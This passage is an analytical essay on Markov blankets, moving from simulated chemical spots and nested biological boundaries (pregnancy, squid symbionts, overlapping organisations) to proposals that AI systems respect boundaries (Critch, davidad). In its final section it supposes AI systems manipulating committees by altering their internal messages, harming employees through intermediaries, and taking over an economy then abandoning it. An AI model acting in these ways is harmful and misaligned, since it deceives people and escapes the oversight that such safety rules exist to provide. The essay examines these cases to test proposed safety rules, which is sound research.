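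Pearson averaged the core, the surroundings and the boundary. Averaging the core and the surroundings can only hide dependence between them, so the leaks show that the two are dependent given the boundary averages. But averaging the boundary can create dependence, as the Gaussian example shows, so the full pattern of concentrations along the edge might screen the core from the surroundings better than the averages did.

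Pearson also tried thicker boundaries by conditioning on averages over a band around each spot as well as on the flow. The surroundings then began beyond the band. For comparison, Pearson ran the same analysis on disks of equal size in places without a spot. A typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels.

| Width of band (pixels) | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots (nats) | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
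| Dependence for empty disks (nats) | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation noise. A band slightly thicker than a spot's radius leaves almost no measurable dependence between interior and exterior, as expected of an approximate blanket. But an empty disk needs a thinner band, so the screening comes from the chemical field and does not mark out the spots as individuals. Averages can hide dependence, so the zeros also do not prove that the full interior and exterior are independent.

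Division raises a further difficulty because a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, while a spot's boundary moves across the grid and eventually splits in two. Each daughter spot then becomes part of the other's surroundings. The segmentation has to pick new grid points in every snapshot, and because it picks them according to the concentrations, the selection itself could make inside and outside look dependent. A leak also appeared with a second segmentation method, but Pearson notes that this does not rule out the problem. For a dividing spot, one can test a rule that chooses the boundary at each moment, but not a fixed blanket.

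Pearson did not measure screening at the moment of division, but the age of the spots gives some indirect evidence. The correlation left after conditioning on the flow is −0.097 in the youngest third of spots and about four times as strong in older ones. Daughters therefore do not seem to inherit the leak at full strength, and it builds up as they age. In touching pairs of spots, which may include some that are still dividing, conditioning on the flow reduced a small dependence from 0.039 to 0.017 nats.

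The spots also lack the clear separation of timescales that would make it safe to keep only slow boundary variables. Fluctuations last about 60 time units in the flow, 48 in the core and 62 in the surroundings. Averaged over 689 divisions, a variational free energy calculated from the flow rises before division and falls afterwards. But this pattern is not evidence of a blanket, because Pearson could calculate the free energy even though the boundary does not screen the core from the surroundings.

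## Nested, shared and crossing boundaries in living systems

Organisms fit only partly into a nested hierarchy, because they share boundaries with their neighbours and sometimes share parts as well. Writers on the free energy principle often picture life as more neatly nested. For example, Ramstead and colleagues describe blankets of blankets "all the way up, and all the way down", from cells to societies, in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*.

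### What a consistent hierarchy requires

Let a system consist of an interior together with its blanket, like Friston's particles. A hierarchy of such systems is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- Any two systems are nested or disjoint.
- If one system is nested in another, it lies entirely within the other's interior, blanket included.

In the copying chain, the interior {4} and its blanket {3,5} together make up the interior {3,4,5} of a larger system, whose blanket is {2,6}. These two systems form a consistent hierarchy. Living things differ from this pattern in three ways.

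A skin cell breaks the second condition because part of its membrane faces the outside world and belongs to both the cell's blanket and the body's. The same happens in the chain when {3} is the part, because its blanket {2,4} shares variable 2 with the blanket of {3,4,5}. A body made of cells can't avoid this overlap, since some cells have to be at the surface. Friston's recursive procedure depends on it, because it builds each higher-level blanket out of lower-level particles. The departure is mild, since under strict positivity, shielding the part still never requires variables from beyond the whole's blanket.

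Two systems can also have separate interiors but share blanket variables. Neighbouring plant cells, for example, share the layer that glues their walls together. In the chain, {3} and {5} share variable 4, which screens them from each other. This makes combining the two systems awkward, because part of their joint boundary lies between them unless we move 4 into the interior.

The most serious departure is a crossing, where two interiors share some members but each also has members of its own. For example, the interiors {3,4,5} and {5,6,7} cross at variable 5. Variables 4 and 6 are then each inside one system and on the boundary of the other.

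### How a variable's role changes with the level

Friston's labels (internal, sensory, active and external) describe a variable's relation to a chosen interior, so the same variable can have different labels at different levels. The table uses blood sugar control as an example, in which pancreatic cells release the hormone insulin and liver cells respond to it.

| Variable | For a pancreatic cell | For a liver cell | For the body |
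|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin that the pancreatic cell releases | active | external | internal |
| Insulin bound to the liver cell's receptors | external | sensory | internal |
| Enzymes inside the liver cell | external | internal | internal |
| Glucose that the liver cell releases | external | active | internal |
| Light-sensitive pigment in the eye | external | external | sensory |
| Contraction of a hand muscle | external | external | active |
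| The weather | external | external | external |

The same state can have different labels relative to different boundaries without contradiction, just as a place can be north of one town and south of another. Nesting does limit which combinations of labels are possible. Anything external to the body is also external to every cell inside it, and anything internal to a liver cell is also internal to the body.

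The division of a Markov blanket into sensory and active states does not always hold at the next level up. Nerve fibres run from the brainstem to the hair cells of the inner ear and change how strongly those cells respond to sound. The signal in a fibre is an active state of the neuron but an internal state of the body. Friston's scheme does not allow an internal state to influence a sensory state directly, as this signal does. We can't relabel the hair cells as active states either, because sound influences them directly. They can still belong to the body's Markov blanket, since conditional independence does not require dividing the blanket into sensory and active states.

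### Pregnancy

Ciaunica, Levin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nested Selves* that everyone starts life inside another person's body. They treat the fetus as one self-organising system nested within another, and give the immune system a large role in keeping the two distinct. The immune systems of mother and fetus have to coordinate an exchange of resources and information that keeps both viable. The paper proposes mechanisms for this relationship, focusing on shared Markov blankets, but its abstract mentions no test or derivation of conditional independence.

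Santaguida, Pagnoni and Bergamasco (2026) build on this work in *The fetus/infant*, suggesting that the placenta has properties analogous to those of a Markov blanket. They assign the mother and fetus a set of blankets each, and treat the pair as a higher-order agent that acts to keep the relationship stable. They distinguish their hypotheses from established findings, and this analogy belongs with the hypotheses.

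The placenta alone is unlikely to screen the fetus from the mother. Santaguida and colleagues mention that the mother's movements influence the fetus's activity, and movement can reach the fetus through the wall of the uterus, bypassing the placenta. The placenta also acts on both sides, for instance by sending hormones to the mother and nutrients to the fetus. When a boundary drives both of its sides, as in the example of x, b and y, its present state does not fully separate them.

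A researcher could test the proposal by recording the heart rates of mother and fetus alongside candidate boundary variables, such as blood flow in the placenta and pressure on the wall of the uterus. If the two heart rates still share information given those variables and their recent history, the variables do not fully separate mother and fetus. Finding no shared information would be weaker evidence, since other quantities in mother and fetus might still share information.

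Even a successful test would leave open how to draw the hierarchy. If we treat the fetus as part of the mother, the two systems are nested. If we instead place mother and fetus side by side within a larger pair, with the placenta in both blankets, the blanket of their combined interiors includes the placenta, although it lies between them. The pair then has a purely outer boundary only if we count the placenta as part of the pair's interior. Because the placenta contains tissue from both mother and fetus, we can also include it in the interior of each, in which case the two systems cross. All three descriptions can be correct at once because they concern different sets of variables.

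Some philosophers and biologists deny that mother and fetus are two well-defined individuals. According to *The Placenta and the Integration of Mother and Fetus* (Oxford University Press), they hold that neither has a separately delineated anatomy, immune system or physiology. They propose calling the pregnant mammal a "gravida", which they regard as a transient form in the life cycle. Finding a Markov blanket around the fetus would not refute them, because every part of a blanketed system has one.

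The number of individuals can also be unsettled earlier in development. Ciaunica and colleagues note that interactions between cells determine how many individuals develop from a single blastoderm, an early sheet of embryonic cells. At that stage one can draw a Markov blanket around the whole sheet or around either half, and the definition of a blanket does not determine whether to count one embryo or two.

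Some overlap lasts long after birth. Literary Hub's *How Pregnancy Forever Transforms the Body and the Mind* describes microchimerism, in which cells pass between mother and fetus and persist in both. The cells can also turn up in a later sibling. Whether two organisms cross can therefore depend on how we decide which cells are theirs. Mother and child cross if we define the mother as all cells with her genome and the child as all cells inside the child's skin, but they are disjoint if we go by location alone.

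### A squid and its bacteria

The Hawaiian bobtail squid hunts at night with the help of *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in its light organ. The bacteria's glow hides the squid's shadow from predators below. Sims (2020), in *How to count biological minds*, argues that the squid and bacteria together form a biological individual with its own mind, in a very thin sense of "mind", and that each partner remains such an individual too.

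The argument depends on a distinction between one-way integration, as when a spider uses its web to keep itself going, and mutual integration, as when squid and bacteria use each other. The squid feeds the bacteria mucus and eliminates their competitors, while the bacteria move into the deeper crypts of the light organ and use up oxygen there. Sims describes each partner as acting on predictions about the other's part in a larger system, though "prediction" here refers to their dynamics and doesn't imply conscious thought. He argues that when this goes on long enough, the pair settles into its own characteristic pattern and acquires "a new shared Markov blanket", with everything else external.

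His evidence is that neither partner can produce light alone in the wild. The bacteria glow only when they are densely packed, which does not happen in open water, and the squid can't produce light without them. This is good evidence that the two work together, but not that any boundary screens them jointly from the sea. Partners can cooperate closely even if the boundary around them leaks, and a sealed boundary can enclose things that don't interact.

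Sims also stipulates some of the hierarchy. He treats the whole colony, which can contain a billion bacteria, as a single individual, and places it at a smaller and faster scale than the squid "on intuitive grounds". In his account, the squid plays the active role in the larger system and the bacteria play the sensory role. This gives the pair's blanket its active and sensory states, but the account does not specify what the blanket encloses.

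The daily cycle makes the choice of variables matter. At dawn the squid expels up to 95% of the bacteria into the sea. A colony of a billion would shrink to 50 million, and four or five doublings would restore it by evening. If the variables describe particular bacteria, most of the colony is in open water by mid-morning, and a blanket around it would have to follow them there. A fixed blanket is plausible only if the variables describe the contents of the light organ, because that system stays in one place while its occupants change.

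Sims answers that individuality comes in degrees. The pair is most fully an individual at night and least so just after dawn, but it keeps its capacity to glow throughout, so Sims doesn't have to say that a new individual appears every evening. Blankets can also be treated as a matter of degree, since a leak can be large or small. The two scales need not agree, because integration is how strongly the partners interact with each other, while a leak is what passes between the pair and the outside world without going through the blanket.

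### A person who belongs to two organisations

The boundaries of human groups cross more often than those of organisms. *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* describes organisations and nations as large Markov blankets with people nested inside them, because each maintains a boundary between inside and outside. But a person can belong to several organisations, none of which contains the others.

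Suppose the variables in the copying chain are the opinions of nine people, each of whom usually adopts the previous person's opinion. Persons 3, 4 and 5 work in a hospital, and persons 5, 6 and 7 sing in a choir. The hospital's blanket is {2,6}, so it includes a singer who may never have been inside the hospital. If the hospital's managers treat only person 2 as their contact with the outside, their boundary leaks 0.41 bits, all of it through person 5, who belongs to both groups.

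The problem is that neither organisation's boundary can be described without mentioning a member of the other. The overlap itself is not a problem, since person 5 has a blanket, {4,6}, made up of one colleague and one fellow singer.

A more detailed model can remove the crossing by splitting person 5 into three variables: what she does at work, what she does in the choir, and everything else about her, such as her memory and mood. If the two roles affect each other only through the third variable, the hospital contains her work role, the choir contains her singing role, and the third variable lies in both blankets. The interiors no longer overlap, but the two systems still share a blanket variable. If the roles affect each other directly, as when a night shift clashes with a rehearsal, each role also enters the other organisation's blanket. Finer variables can therefore turn a crossing into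 a milder kind of sharing, but they do not produce a consistent hierarchy.

### Accepting every boundary

Some researchers accept this overlap. Bruineberg and colleagues cite the philosopher Andy Clark among those who use Markov blankets to argue about the boundaries of the mind. Clark holds that organisms have neither a unique boundary nor a fixed one. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, similarly privilege no boundary. For them, which one matters depends on the level under study and on what the researcher wants to explain.

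Pluralism works well for pregnancy and the squid. A physiologist studying the mother's circulation and one studying the fetus's growth can draw different boundaries without either being wrong.

Pluralism accepts far too many boundaries. An interior of just 20 variables has over a million parts, each with a blanket. Pluralists therefore need a way to exclude arbitrary parts, such as half a liver. They could require that a system keep returning to a characteristic set of states, as proponents of the free energy principle do. That does not help much, because a random handful of molecules in a healthy cell also stays within its usual range for as long as the cell does. If researchers instead exclude parts according to their own interests, pluralism becomes hard to distinguish from the view that boundaries are only tools.

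### Keeping only one of the overlapping systems

Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, takes the opposite approach. It scores each system by how much its causal structure as a whole exceeds that of its parts. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest score counts as conscious. Since a part overlaps with its whole, this rule excludes nested systems as well as crossing ones.

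The theory is about consciousness, but Desmond and Huneman (2022) propose that measures of integration are easier to interpret as measures of agency. Combined with the exclusion rule, their proposal would allow at most one agent among any set of overlapping candidates. One could also accept the proposal without the rule, because what a score measures doesn't determine whether only the highest score counts.

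Exclusion can make the squid's status as an agent change abruptly, which is hard to accept. Suppose the squid alone scores 10, while the pair's score rises from 9 in the morning to 11 at night. When the pair's score passed 10 in the evening, the squid would stop counting as an agent, although hardly anything about it had changed. It would count again after the bacteria left at dawn. A theory that lets individuality vary by degrees avoids these jumps.

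Sims also questions the intuition behind exclusion, the principle that one organism cannot be part of another, which biologists and philosophers have defended. In his view, the principle is appealing because nesting seems odd for units of reproduction. It is much less appealing for physiological individuals, whose parts cooperate to keep the whole intact. The squid and its bacteria reproduce separately but can still be parts of one physiological system.

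A gentler form of exclusion would forbid crossing but allow nesting. Here the mathematics is more helpful. Recall that J(A) is the information that A shares with its surroundings. It is the same whether we start from A or from the surroundings, so the submodular inequality also applies to A and the complement of A′. Writing A ∖ A′ for the members of A outside A′, this gives

J(A) + J(A′) ≥ J(A ∖ A′) + J(A′ ∖ A).

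We can therefore replace two crossing sets with a nested pair (their overlap and their union) or a disjoint pair (each set minus the overlap) without increasing the total information that the sets share with their surroundings. In the chain, the crossing sets {3,4,5} and {5,6,7} share a total of 1.87 bits, while the disjoint sets {3,4} and {6,7} share 1.73 bits.

An extension of a classical theorem about cuts in networks shows that every finite system has a hierarchy of sets that do not cross. For every two variables, some set in this hierarchy separates them and shares no more information with its surroundings than any other set that separates them.

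The hierarchy may be uninformative. For the chain, one such hierarchy is {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3}, up to {1,…,8}. Each of these sets shares 0.53 bits with its surroundings, less than the 0.94 bits that {3,4,5} shares, so this compact group in the middle of the chain never appears. The theorem also does not show that crossing systems are unreal, since the choir and the hospital exist even if other groupings of the same people are more self-contained.

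### Counting only boundaries that a system maintains

Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that organisms differ from machines in continually destroying and regenerating their boundaries and other components. On her view, stable Markov blankets are not features of organisms, or of any model that captures what organisms need to exist.

This suggests looking for the process that renews a boundary instead of for a fixed set of boundary variables. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, develop a theory along these lines. They characterise organisms by organisational closure, meaning that they produce and maintain the constraints that make their own processes possible. An enzyme, for example, constrains which reactions happen in a cell, and the cell's reactions replace the enzyme when it breaks down. Constraints act, decay and return on different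 timescales, so closure exists only over a span of time.

In this theory, Markov blankets are modelling tools applied after the organisation has been worked out. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have a probabilistic steady-state description. For them, the important question is whether the system itself regenerates the relevant organisation and depends on it to survive. They also allow one structure to have several causal roles, which can change with the scale, much as insulin's role does in the table. They hold that experiments, including interventions, are needed to establish whether a real system has the organisation shown in a diagram of closure.

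Closure handles some cases well. It excludes half a liver with some lung, because no process maintains that combination, and it includes the skin, because the body keeps making new skin cells although the old ones are constantly lost.

Other cases are harder, because we can't tell whether a boundary is self-maintained without first deciding which processes belong to the self. A mature human red blood cell has no nucleus and can't make new proteins, so by itself it fails the test despite its membrane. If we include whatever maintains it, we have to include the bone marrow and then the whole body. A fetus depends on its mother in the same way, yet many people would hesitate to say it has no boundary of its own.

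One way to avoid the circularity is to look for loops of mutual maintenance without deciding in advance where the system ends. Suppose processes a and b maintain each other, and so do b and c. Then {a,b} and {b,c} are closed loops that cross at b, and the larger set {a,b,c} is closed as well. In general, two loops that share a process together form a larger one, so the largest loops never cross. A defender of closure must therefore choose between counting only the largest loops and counting all of them. Counting only the largest brings back exclusion and might make the squid and its bacteria a single system. Counting all of them allows crossings, but still admits far fewer systems than unrestricted pluralism does.

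Closure also doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket with something outside it, because a set of processes can maintain itself while interacting with everything around it. Showing that a system has both properties requires testing for each.

### Treating boundaries as the modeller's choice

Bruineberg and colleagues extend their distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets to two research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist uses a blanket to reason about a system. "Inference within a model" treats the blanket as a literal boundary of a system that itself performs inference.

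Their adaptation of a textbook example shows how much a Markov blanket depends on the choice of variables. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, which sets off a motion-sensitive alarm. A power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone when they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it hasn't gone off. In this model, the blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge.

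The blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes, even when the house stays the same. Leaving out the power surge shrinks the blanket to three variables. Keeping the surge but leaving out the alarm expands the blanket to all six remaining variables, so nothing is external. John's tinnitus then becomes relevant because it affects how strongly his call counts as evidence of movement.

A realist can reply that the modeller chooses which variables to include, but not which of them form the blanket. The same probabilities determine all three blankets, and a modeller who claimed that John's tinnitus was irrelevant in the model without the alarm would be mistaken. A blanket is like the shortest route between two towns, which depends on which roads are on the map but is still a fact about those roads.

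A commentary published with the paper argues that no one should expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary. It adds that using additional assumptions to choose one is neither arbitrary nor a reason to regard boundaries as mere tools. A biologist may have good reasons to draw one boundary when studying digestion and another when studying movement.

Bruineberg and colleagues object only to deriving real boundaries from the mathematics alone, so both sides agree that something besides conditional independence has to select the boundary. They disagree about whether that something is a fact about the system or a choice made by the investigator. Organisational closure could be such a fact, but only if researchers can identify the loops of mutually dependent processes without first deciding which organism they are looking for.

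## Respecting boundaries at several scales at once

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that an advanced AI system should respect the boundaries of living systems. It would stay out of people's bodies and minds, and perhaps out of the inner workings of animals, families and states. The proposal is attractive because such a rule might prevent a catastrophe without anyone having to write down all of human values first.

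The proposal covers many scales from the start. Lakin (2023), in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, quotes AI researcher Andrew Critch's list of boundaries, which begins with a cell membrane and a person's skin and ends with a national border. Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, describe David "davidad" Dalrymple's plan, under which an AI must not cross boundary lines "at various levels of the world-model", the formal description of the world against which the AI's plans are checked. Davidad hopes that keeping every item on a short list of features people can understand, including boundary crossings, near zero would make human survival very likely.

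A designer might hope that respect at one level brings respect at the others. It does not, in either direction.

### Critch's definition and his two measures

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world at each moment into four parts:

- the viscera V, which are the system's interior;
- the active boundary A, whose features the viscera mainly control, such as a person's movements;
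- the passive boundary P, whose features the environment mainly controls, such as what a person's eyes register;
- the environment E, which is everything else.

Critch defines a living system as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its viscera from its environment. The boundary has an active and a passive side, and Critch calls it an "approximate directed Markov blanket". The boundary and viscera together make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

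The four parts resemble Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states, but Critch tests the separation differently. He looks one time step ahead. Writing V⁺ for the viscera one step later, and I for mutual information in bits, his measures at each step are

infiltration = I(V⁺, A⁺ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P⁺, E⁺ ; V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next interior and next actions, beyond what the system's own state and perceptions already provide. Information that arrives through the passive boundary doesn't count. If Bob sees a coin land heads, nothing has infiltrated him, but if someone implants a memory of the coin, one bit has. Exfiltration is the same idea in the outward direction, so reading Bob's mind counts but watching his actions doesn't.

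Defining infiltration in terms of x's next state avoids one difficulty with ordinary blankets. In the earlier example where x and y both follow b, the present value of b does not screen x from y. But if x is the viscera, b the passive boundary and y the environment, infiltration is zero, because y adds no information about x's next state.

Critch defines a decision rule as a function that predicts V⁺ and A⁺ from V, A and P alone. Such a rule can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero, because otherwise something in the environment also helps determine what the system does.

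Critch leaves open how to combine the steps into one figure, and suggests an average, a discounted average or the maximum. The choice determines how much a single crossing counts, from nothing under a plain average over an endless history to its full amount under the maximum.

Infiltration also understates or misses the influence of predictable intruders, because it is a form of mutual information, which is low when the intruder's behaviour varies little. Suppose an outsider tosses a fair coin at every step and overwrites one bit of Bob's memory with the result, which gives 1 bit of infiltration. If the outsider writes "heads" 99% of the time, infiltration drops to 0.08 bits, and if the outsider always writes "heads", it is zero, even though Bob has no control over that bit of memory.

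Davidad's definition handles the constant intruder better. In a comment on Lakin (2024), *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he writes that piercing a boundary means making a model that represents the boundary predict worse than it otherwise would have. A model of how Bob's memory normally works would predict the constant overwriting badly, so the intruder counts as piercing the boundary unless someone refits the model to the intruder's habits.

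Another problem is that Critch's formulas use a single clock, which davidad calls inadequate in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). Suppose each step lasts a day. A coin is on the table in the morning, Bob sees it at noon, and by evening he remembers it. His evening memory depends on the morning's environment in a way his morning perceptions do not explain, so the formula gives 1 bit of infiltration for an ordinary act of seeing. A clock fast enough for the quickest system avoids this, but a model of a country usually has no such clock. Coarse models can therefore lose screening by skipping moments as well as by blurring variables.

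### Crossings that register at only one level

Suppose Ann and Bob each start with a perfect boundary and together form a pair, which is also a system. The pair's viscera contain both members' interiors and the channel through which they exchange messages. Its passive boundary contains whatever their eyes and ears take in from outside the pair.

In the first case, Ann tosses a coin privately and then overwrites a bit in Bob's interior with the result. The coin is in Bob's environment and he has not perceived it, so his infiltration is 1 bit. The coin is part of the pair's viscera, so once we know the pair's present state, the outside world gives no further information about what Bob's bit will be, and the pair's infiltration is 0.

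In the second case, Ann sends Bob a one-bit message, and an outsider tosses a coin to decide whether to flip the bit on the way. The channel's next state depends on the outsider's coin, which can't be inferred from anything inside the pair, so the pair's infiltration is 1 bit. Bob's infiltration is 0 because he perceives the altered message through his passive boundary and responds to it by his own rule. Ann's is also 0, since nothing has acted on her.

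With two more cases, every combination occurs:

| What happens | Bob's infiltration | The pair's infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Ann overwrites Bob's bit | 1 | 0 |
| An outsider flips a message from Ann to Bob | 0 | 1 |
| An outsider overwrites Bob's bit | 1 | 1 |
| An outsider shows Bob a coin | 0 | 0 |

An AI that avoids entering any person's mind can still change what a committee decides by altering what its members hear from one another. An AI service that carries a company's internal messages could do this. Conversely, an AI that perfectly guards a country's borders does not protect a citizen from intrusion by neighbours or the government.

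The chain rule for mutual information makes the first half of this precise. Take any member of a larger whole. Let X be the member's viscera and active boundary, Y its passive boundary, F everything else that belongs to the whole (fellow members, the channels between them, the rest of the whole's own boundary), and E the world outside the whole. The member's environment is F and E together, so its infiltration is

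I(X⁺ ; F, E | X, Y) = I(X⁺ ; F | X, Y) + I(X⁺ ; E | X, Y, F).

X, Y and F together make up the entire whole. The last term is therefore what the outside world adds about the member's next state once we know the whole's present state. Since X⁺ is part of the whole's next state, that term can't exceed the whole's infiltration. This gives

member's infiltration ≤ I(X⁺ ; F | X, Y) + whole's infiltration.

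If the whole admits nothing, the last term is zero, and whatever infiltrates a member came from its fellow parts.

"Came from" refers only to the latest step. An outsider might use ordinary speech to persuade Ann to overwrite Bob's bit. Because the speech enters through the pair's passive boundary, the pair's infiltration stays at 0, but Bob's is 1 bit. Similarly, an AI could get an employee hurt by talking to the employee's manager, while leaving the company's boundary intact.

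The derivation also assumes that the member's viscera and active states belong to the viscera or active boundary of the whole. Cells at a sensory surface can break this assumption. For example, light acts directly on a pigment inside a cell of the eye. This is perception for the body, but if we count the pigment as part of the cell's interior, it is also infiltration of the cell from outside the body, and the body's infiltration figure does not limit it.

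A partial converse also holds. If nothing infiltrates any individual member, whatever infiltrates the whole must enter through the channels between members or the senses they direct at one another. This requires each part to have its own source of randomness. Otherwise, an outsider could arrange for Ann and Bob to receive random bits that match or differ as the outsider chooses. Each bit alone is pure noise, so each member's infiltration is 0, but the two bits together reveal the outsider's choice, so the pair's infiltration is 1 bit.

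Adding the group level can catch harms that a rule about persons misses. A commenter asked davidad whether destroying all of someone's food sources, without touching the person, would pierce that person's boundary. He answered that it almost surely would not. But if a village counts as a system whose interior includes its fields, burning them crosses the village's boundary. This case has the same form as the flipped message.

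### Not crossing boundaries and protecting them

"Respect boundaries" can mean that the AI itself must not cross them, or that it must stop anyone from crossing them. The difference only becomes large when there are many boundaries to consider.

Suppose an AI has a list of boundaries it must not cross, and doing nothing crosses none of them. Then it can always comply by doing nothing, however the listed systems nest or overlap, so it never has to cross a boundary at one level to respect a boundary at another.

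The list has to be selective because every part of a blanketed system has a blanket, and anything an AI changes lies in the interior of some set of variables. If the list included every set, the AI would not be permitted to act. Davidad's list is much narrower. Lakin asked him whether he meant mainly the boundaries around humans, and only to some degree those of animals, plants, nations and institutions, and he agreed that this was right to first order.

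Inaction can also be harmful. Davidad holds that omitting a beneficial act is "definitely not" a violation, since the omission changes nothing relative to what would have happened anyway. That baseline is clear enough for a bystander, but it has no single meaning for an AI that is halfway through an operation or already runs the water supply, because people are relying on it to keep acting.

A duty to protect requires a particular outcome, and two such duties can be impossible to fulfil together. If a tumour cell threatens the body it sits in, no action preserves both. *Protecting agent boundaries* breaks any piercing of a boundary into three conditions: there is a threat, the threat meets the victim, and the victim's defence fails. Each condition suggests a remedy. For two people in a quarrel, the gentlest remedy is often to keep them apart, but a threat nested inside its victim can't be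 separated from it without cutting into the victim. The other remedies are to remove the threat or to strengthen the defence, for instance by helping the immune system, and for a tumour both end with dead tumour cells.

The chain rule also limits how outsiders can protect a whole's members. If the whole's infiltration is zero, every threat to its members comes from within, and an outsider who wants to keep infiltration at zero cannot intervene directly. The outsider can only send something through the whole's senses, such as a warning or an argument. For example, an outsider who wants to protect a citizen from a sealed state must either persuade the state or cross its border.

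As Kolly and Segerie describe it, davidad's plan would work against violence and pandemics, but probably not against cancer, because cancer arises inside a person's Markov blanket and an AI would have to cross that blanket to fight it. This limitation matters little for a plan meant to prevent extinction, since cancer does not threaten to kill everyone.

### A virus, a scalpel and a fetus

Pandemics are an easy case only if a virus crosses a boundary. Lakin asks whether it does, since cells generally let viruses in. Lakin also asks how to distinguish a virus from a nutrient without referring to the cell's preferences.

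Critch's measure offers a partial answer. The receptor that admits a virus responds to its outer coat, but the genome inside determines what the cell will do next. Gene therapists rely on this separation when they put different cargo inside the same coat. The receptor's state therefore leaves much of the cell's future unexplained, so by this measure the virus infiltrates. A glucose transporter responds to the molecule it lets through, so its state leaves less unexplained. But this result depends on how much viral genomes vary. If every virus that fits the receptor carried an identical genome, the receptor's state would be enough to identify the genome, and the virus would score as low on infiltration as glucose.

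In davidad's example, a person agrees to let a surgeon cut through their skin to remove a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon. The infiltration is the same for a scalpel cut as for an equally deep stab wound, so no threshold in bits can separate them. The distinction has to come from the history, namely that the patient decided on the surgery beforehand.

Critch sketches a case in which two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up, Alex crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Davidad credits Critch with a fuller vision of "boundary protocols", procedures by which systems could license crossings. He thinks this would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries if it worked out, but he does not see how to fill in the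 mathematics.

The sketch is simpler than surgery in one respect, because Alex and Bailey are at the same level. In surgery, the patient's decision rule allows the operation, but the rules of the tumour cells and of the healthy skin cells in the blade's path do not. Relying on the patient's consent therefore assumes that a person may decide for their cells. Few would dispute this, but it does not follow from the definition of a boundary, which cells meet as well as people do.

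In pregnancy, the levels themselves are in doubt. A commenter on the exchange with davidad asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, and suggests that in such cases people have to choose among several possible boundaries, perhaps by following existing law. The choice matters, for example, when a surgeon operates before birth to repair a fetus's spine. If the fetus is part of the mother, her consent covers the whole operation, as it would for her own tissue. If they are two systems side by side, her consent covers only the surgeon's entry into her own body, and someone must decide on the fetus's behalf. Mother and fetus fit both descriptions, so a protocol would need something other than Markov blankets to choose between the two.

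### Rules for conflicts between levels

Roman Leventov, commenting on Lakin's compilation, doubts that any simple rule could handle such cases. He accepts that researchers can formalise boundaries. His objection is that there are indefinitely many ways to divide the world into systems, that their boundaries conflict across levels, and that no single prohibition sorts the conflicts out. He gives three examples in which respecting boundaries seems to give the wrong answer:

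- a surgeon cuts into a patient;
- someone could have killed Hitler in 1940;
- an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it.

Lakin replies that there is no conflict when a patient consents, though consent does not excuse every boundary crossing. An AI that withdrew promised support would be stealing from the people who relied on the promise. In the case of Hitler, he wonders whether the theory needs a clause such as "minimize net boundary violations", but he is uneasy about how close that comes to utilitarianism.

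The reply about promises works only if the AI made one. Davidad would deal with the third example more directly by giving an AI a few positive duties, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the air breathable. This concedes part of Leventov's point, and davidad openly agrees that boundaries are not sufficient for safety. But Leventov's main complaint was about conflicts between levels, and neither answer provides a way to settle them, though four kinds of rule might.

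One approach is to give priority to a single level, and the natural choice is the person, ranked above both cells and groups. This allows treatment of the tumour and forbids sacrificing people for the sake of an institution's integrity. It doesn't help when both parties are people, as in most violence. It is also too strict if the priority is absolute. Suppose a saboteur is altering the messages that election officials send one another. This crosses the group's boundary but no official's, so an AI could not hold the saboteur's arm for a moment to save the election. Other choices of level are worse, since putting the largest system first lets a state override its citizens' boundaries, and putting the smallest first protects the tumour at the patient's expense. No rule of this kind can rank systems that only partly overlap, like the hospital and the choir that share a member, because neither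 contains the other.

One could instead take a weighted sum of the infiltration of every protected system. A commenter on Lakin's 2024 post suggests something similar. The commenter says that friendships, families and cities all have membranes of a kind, and that the right quantity would be a weighted total over all such systems, with individual humans getting most of the weight without anyone having to build that in by hand. The commenter gives no method for finding the weights.

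Simple addition has a defect that shows up even when only one bit is overwritten. Suppose Bob belongs to a family, the family to a town and the town to a country, and all four systems have a weight of 1. If a foreigner overwrites one bit of Bob's memory, the influence crosses all four boundaries, for a total of 4 bits. If Bob's wife does it, the influence crosses only Bob's boundary, for a total of 1 bit. Abuse within the family therefore counts as a quarter as serious as the same act by a foreigner.

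One possible repair is to use the chain rule to split Bob's infiltration into what came from his family, what the rest of the town adds, what the rest of the country adds and what the world beyond adds. These four parts sum to 1 bit whoever did it. We then need separate entries for the channels between people, or the sum will leave out the flipped message.

Even a repaired sum measures bits, so it gives a bit of a forgotten phone number the same weight as a bit that decides whether Bob lives. It also allows harm to some systems to be offset by benefits to others. If all cells have equal weight, the sum favours removing the tumour, because a tumour a centimetre across has something like a billion cells and the patient's body, which would otherwise die, has about 30 trillion. But the same sum would also allow an AI to cut up one healthy person to supply organs to five others, the utilitarian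 conclusion that worries Lakin.

Davidad once suggested judging a guardian AI only by the most severe violation that any citizen suffers, which avoids some of these trades. Such a guardian would not kill one person to spare many others a small intrusion. But once it could do no more for the worst-off citizen, it would have no reason to prevent lesser violations against the others.

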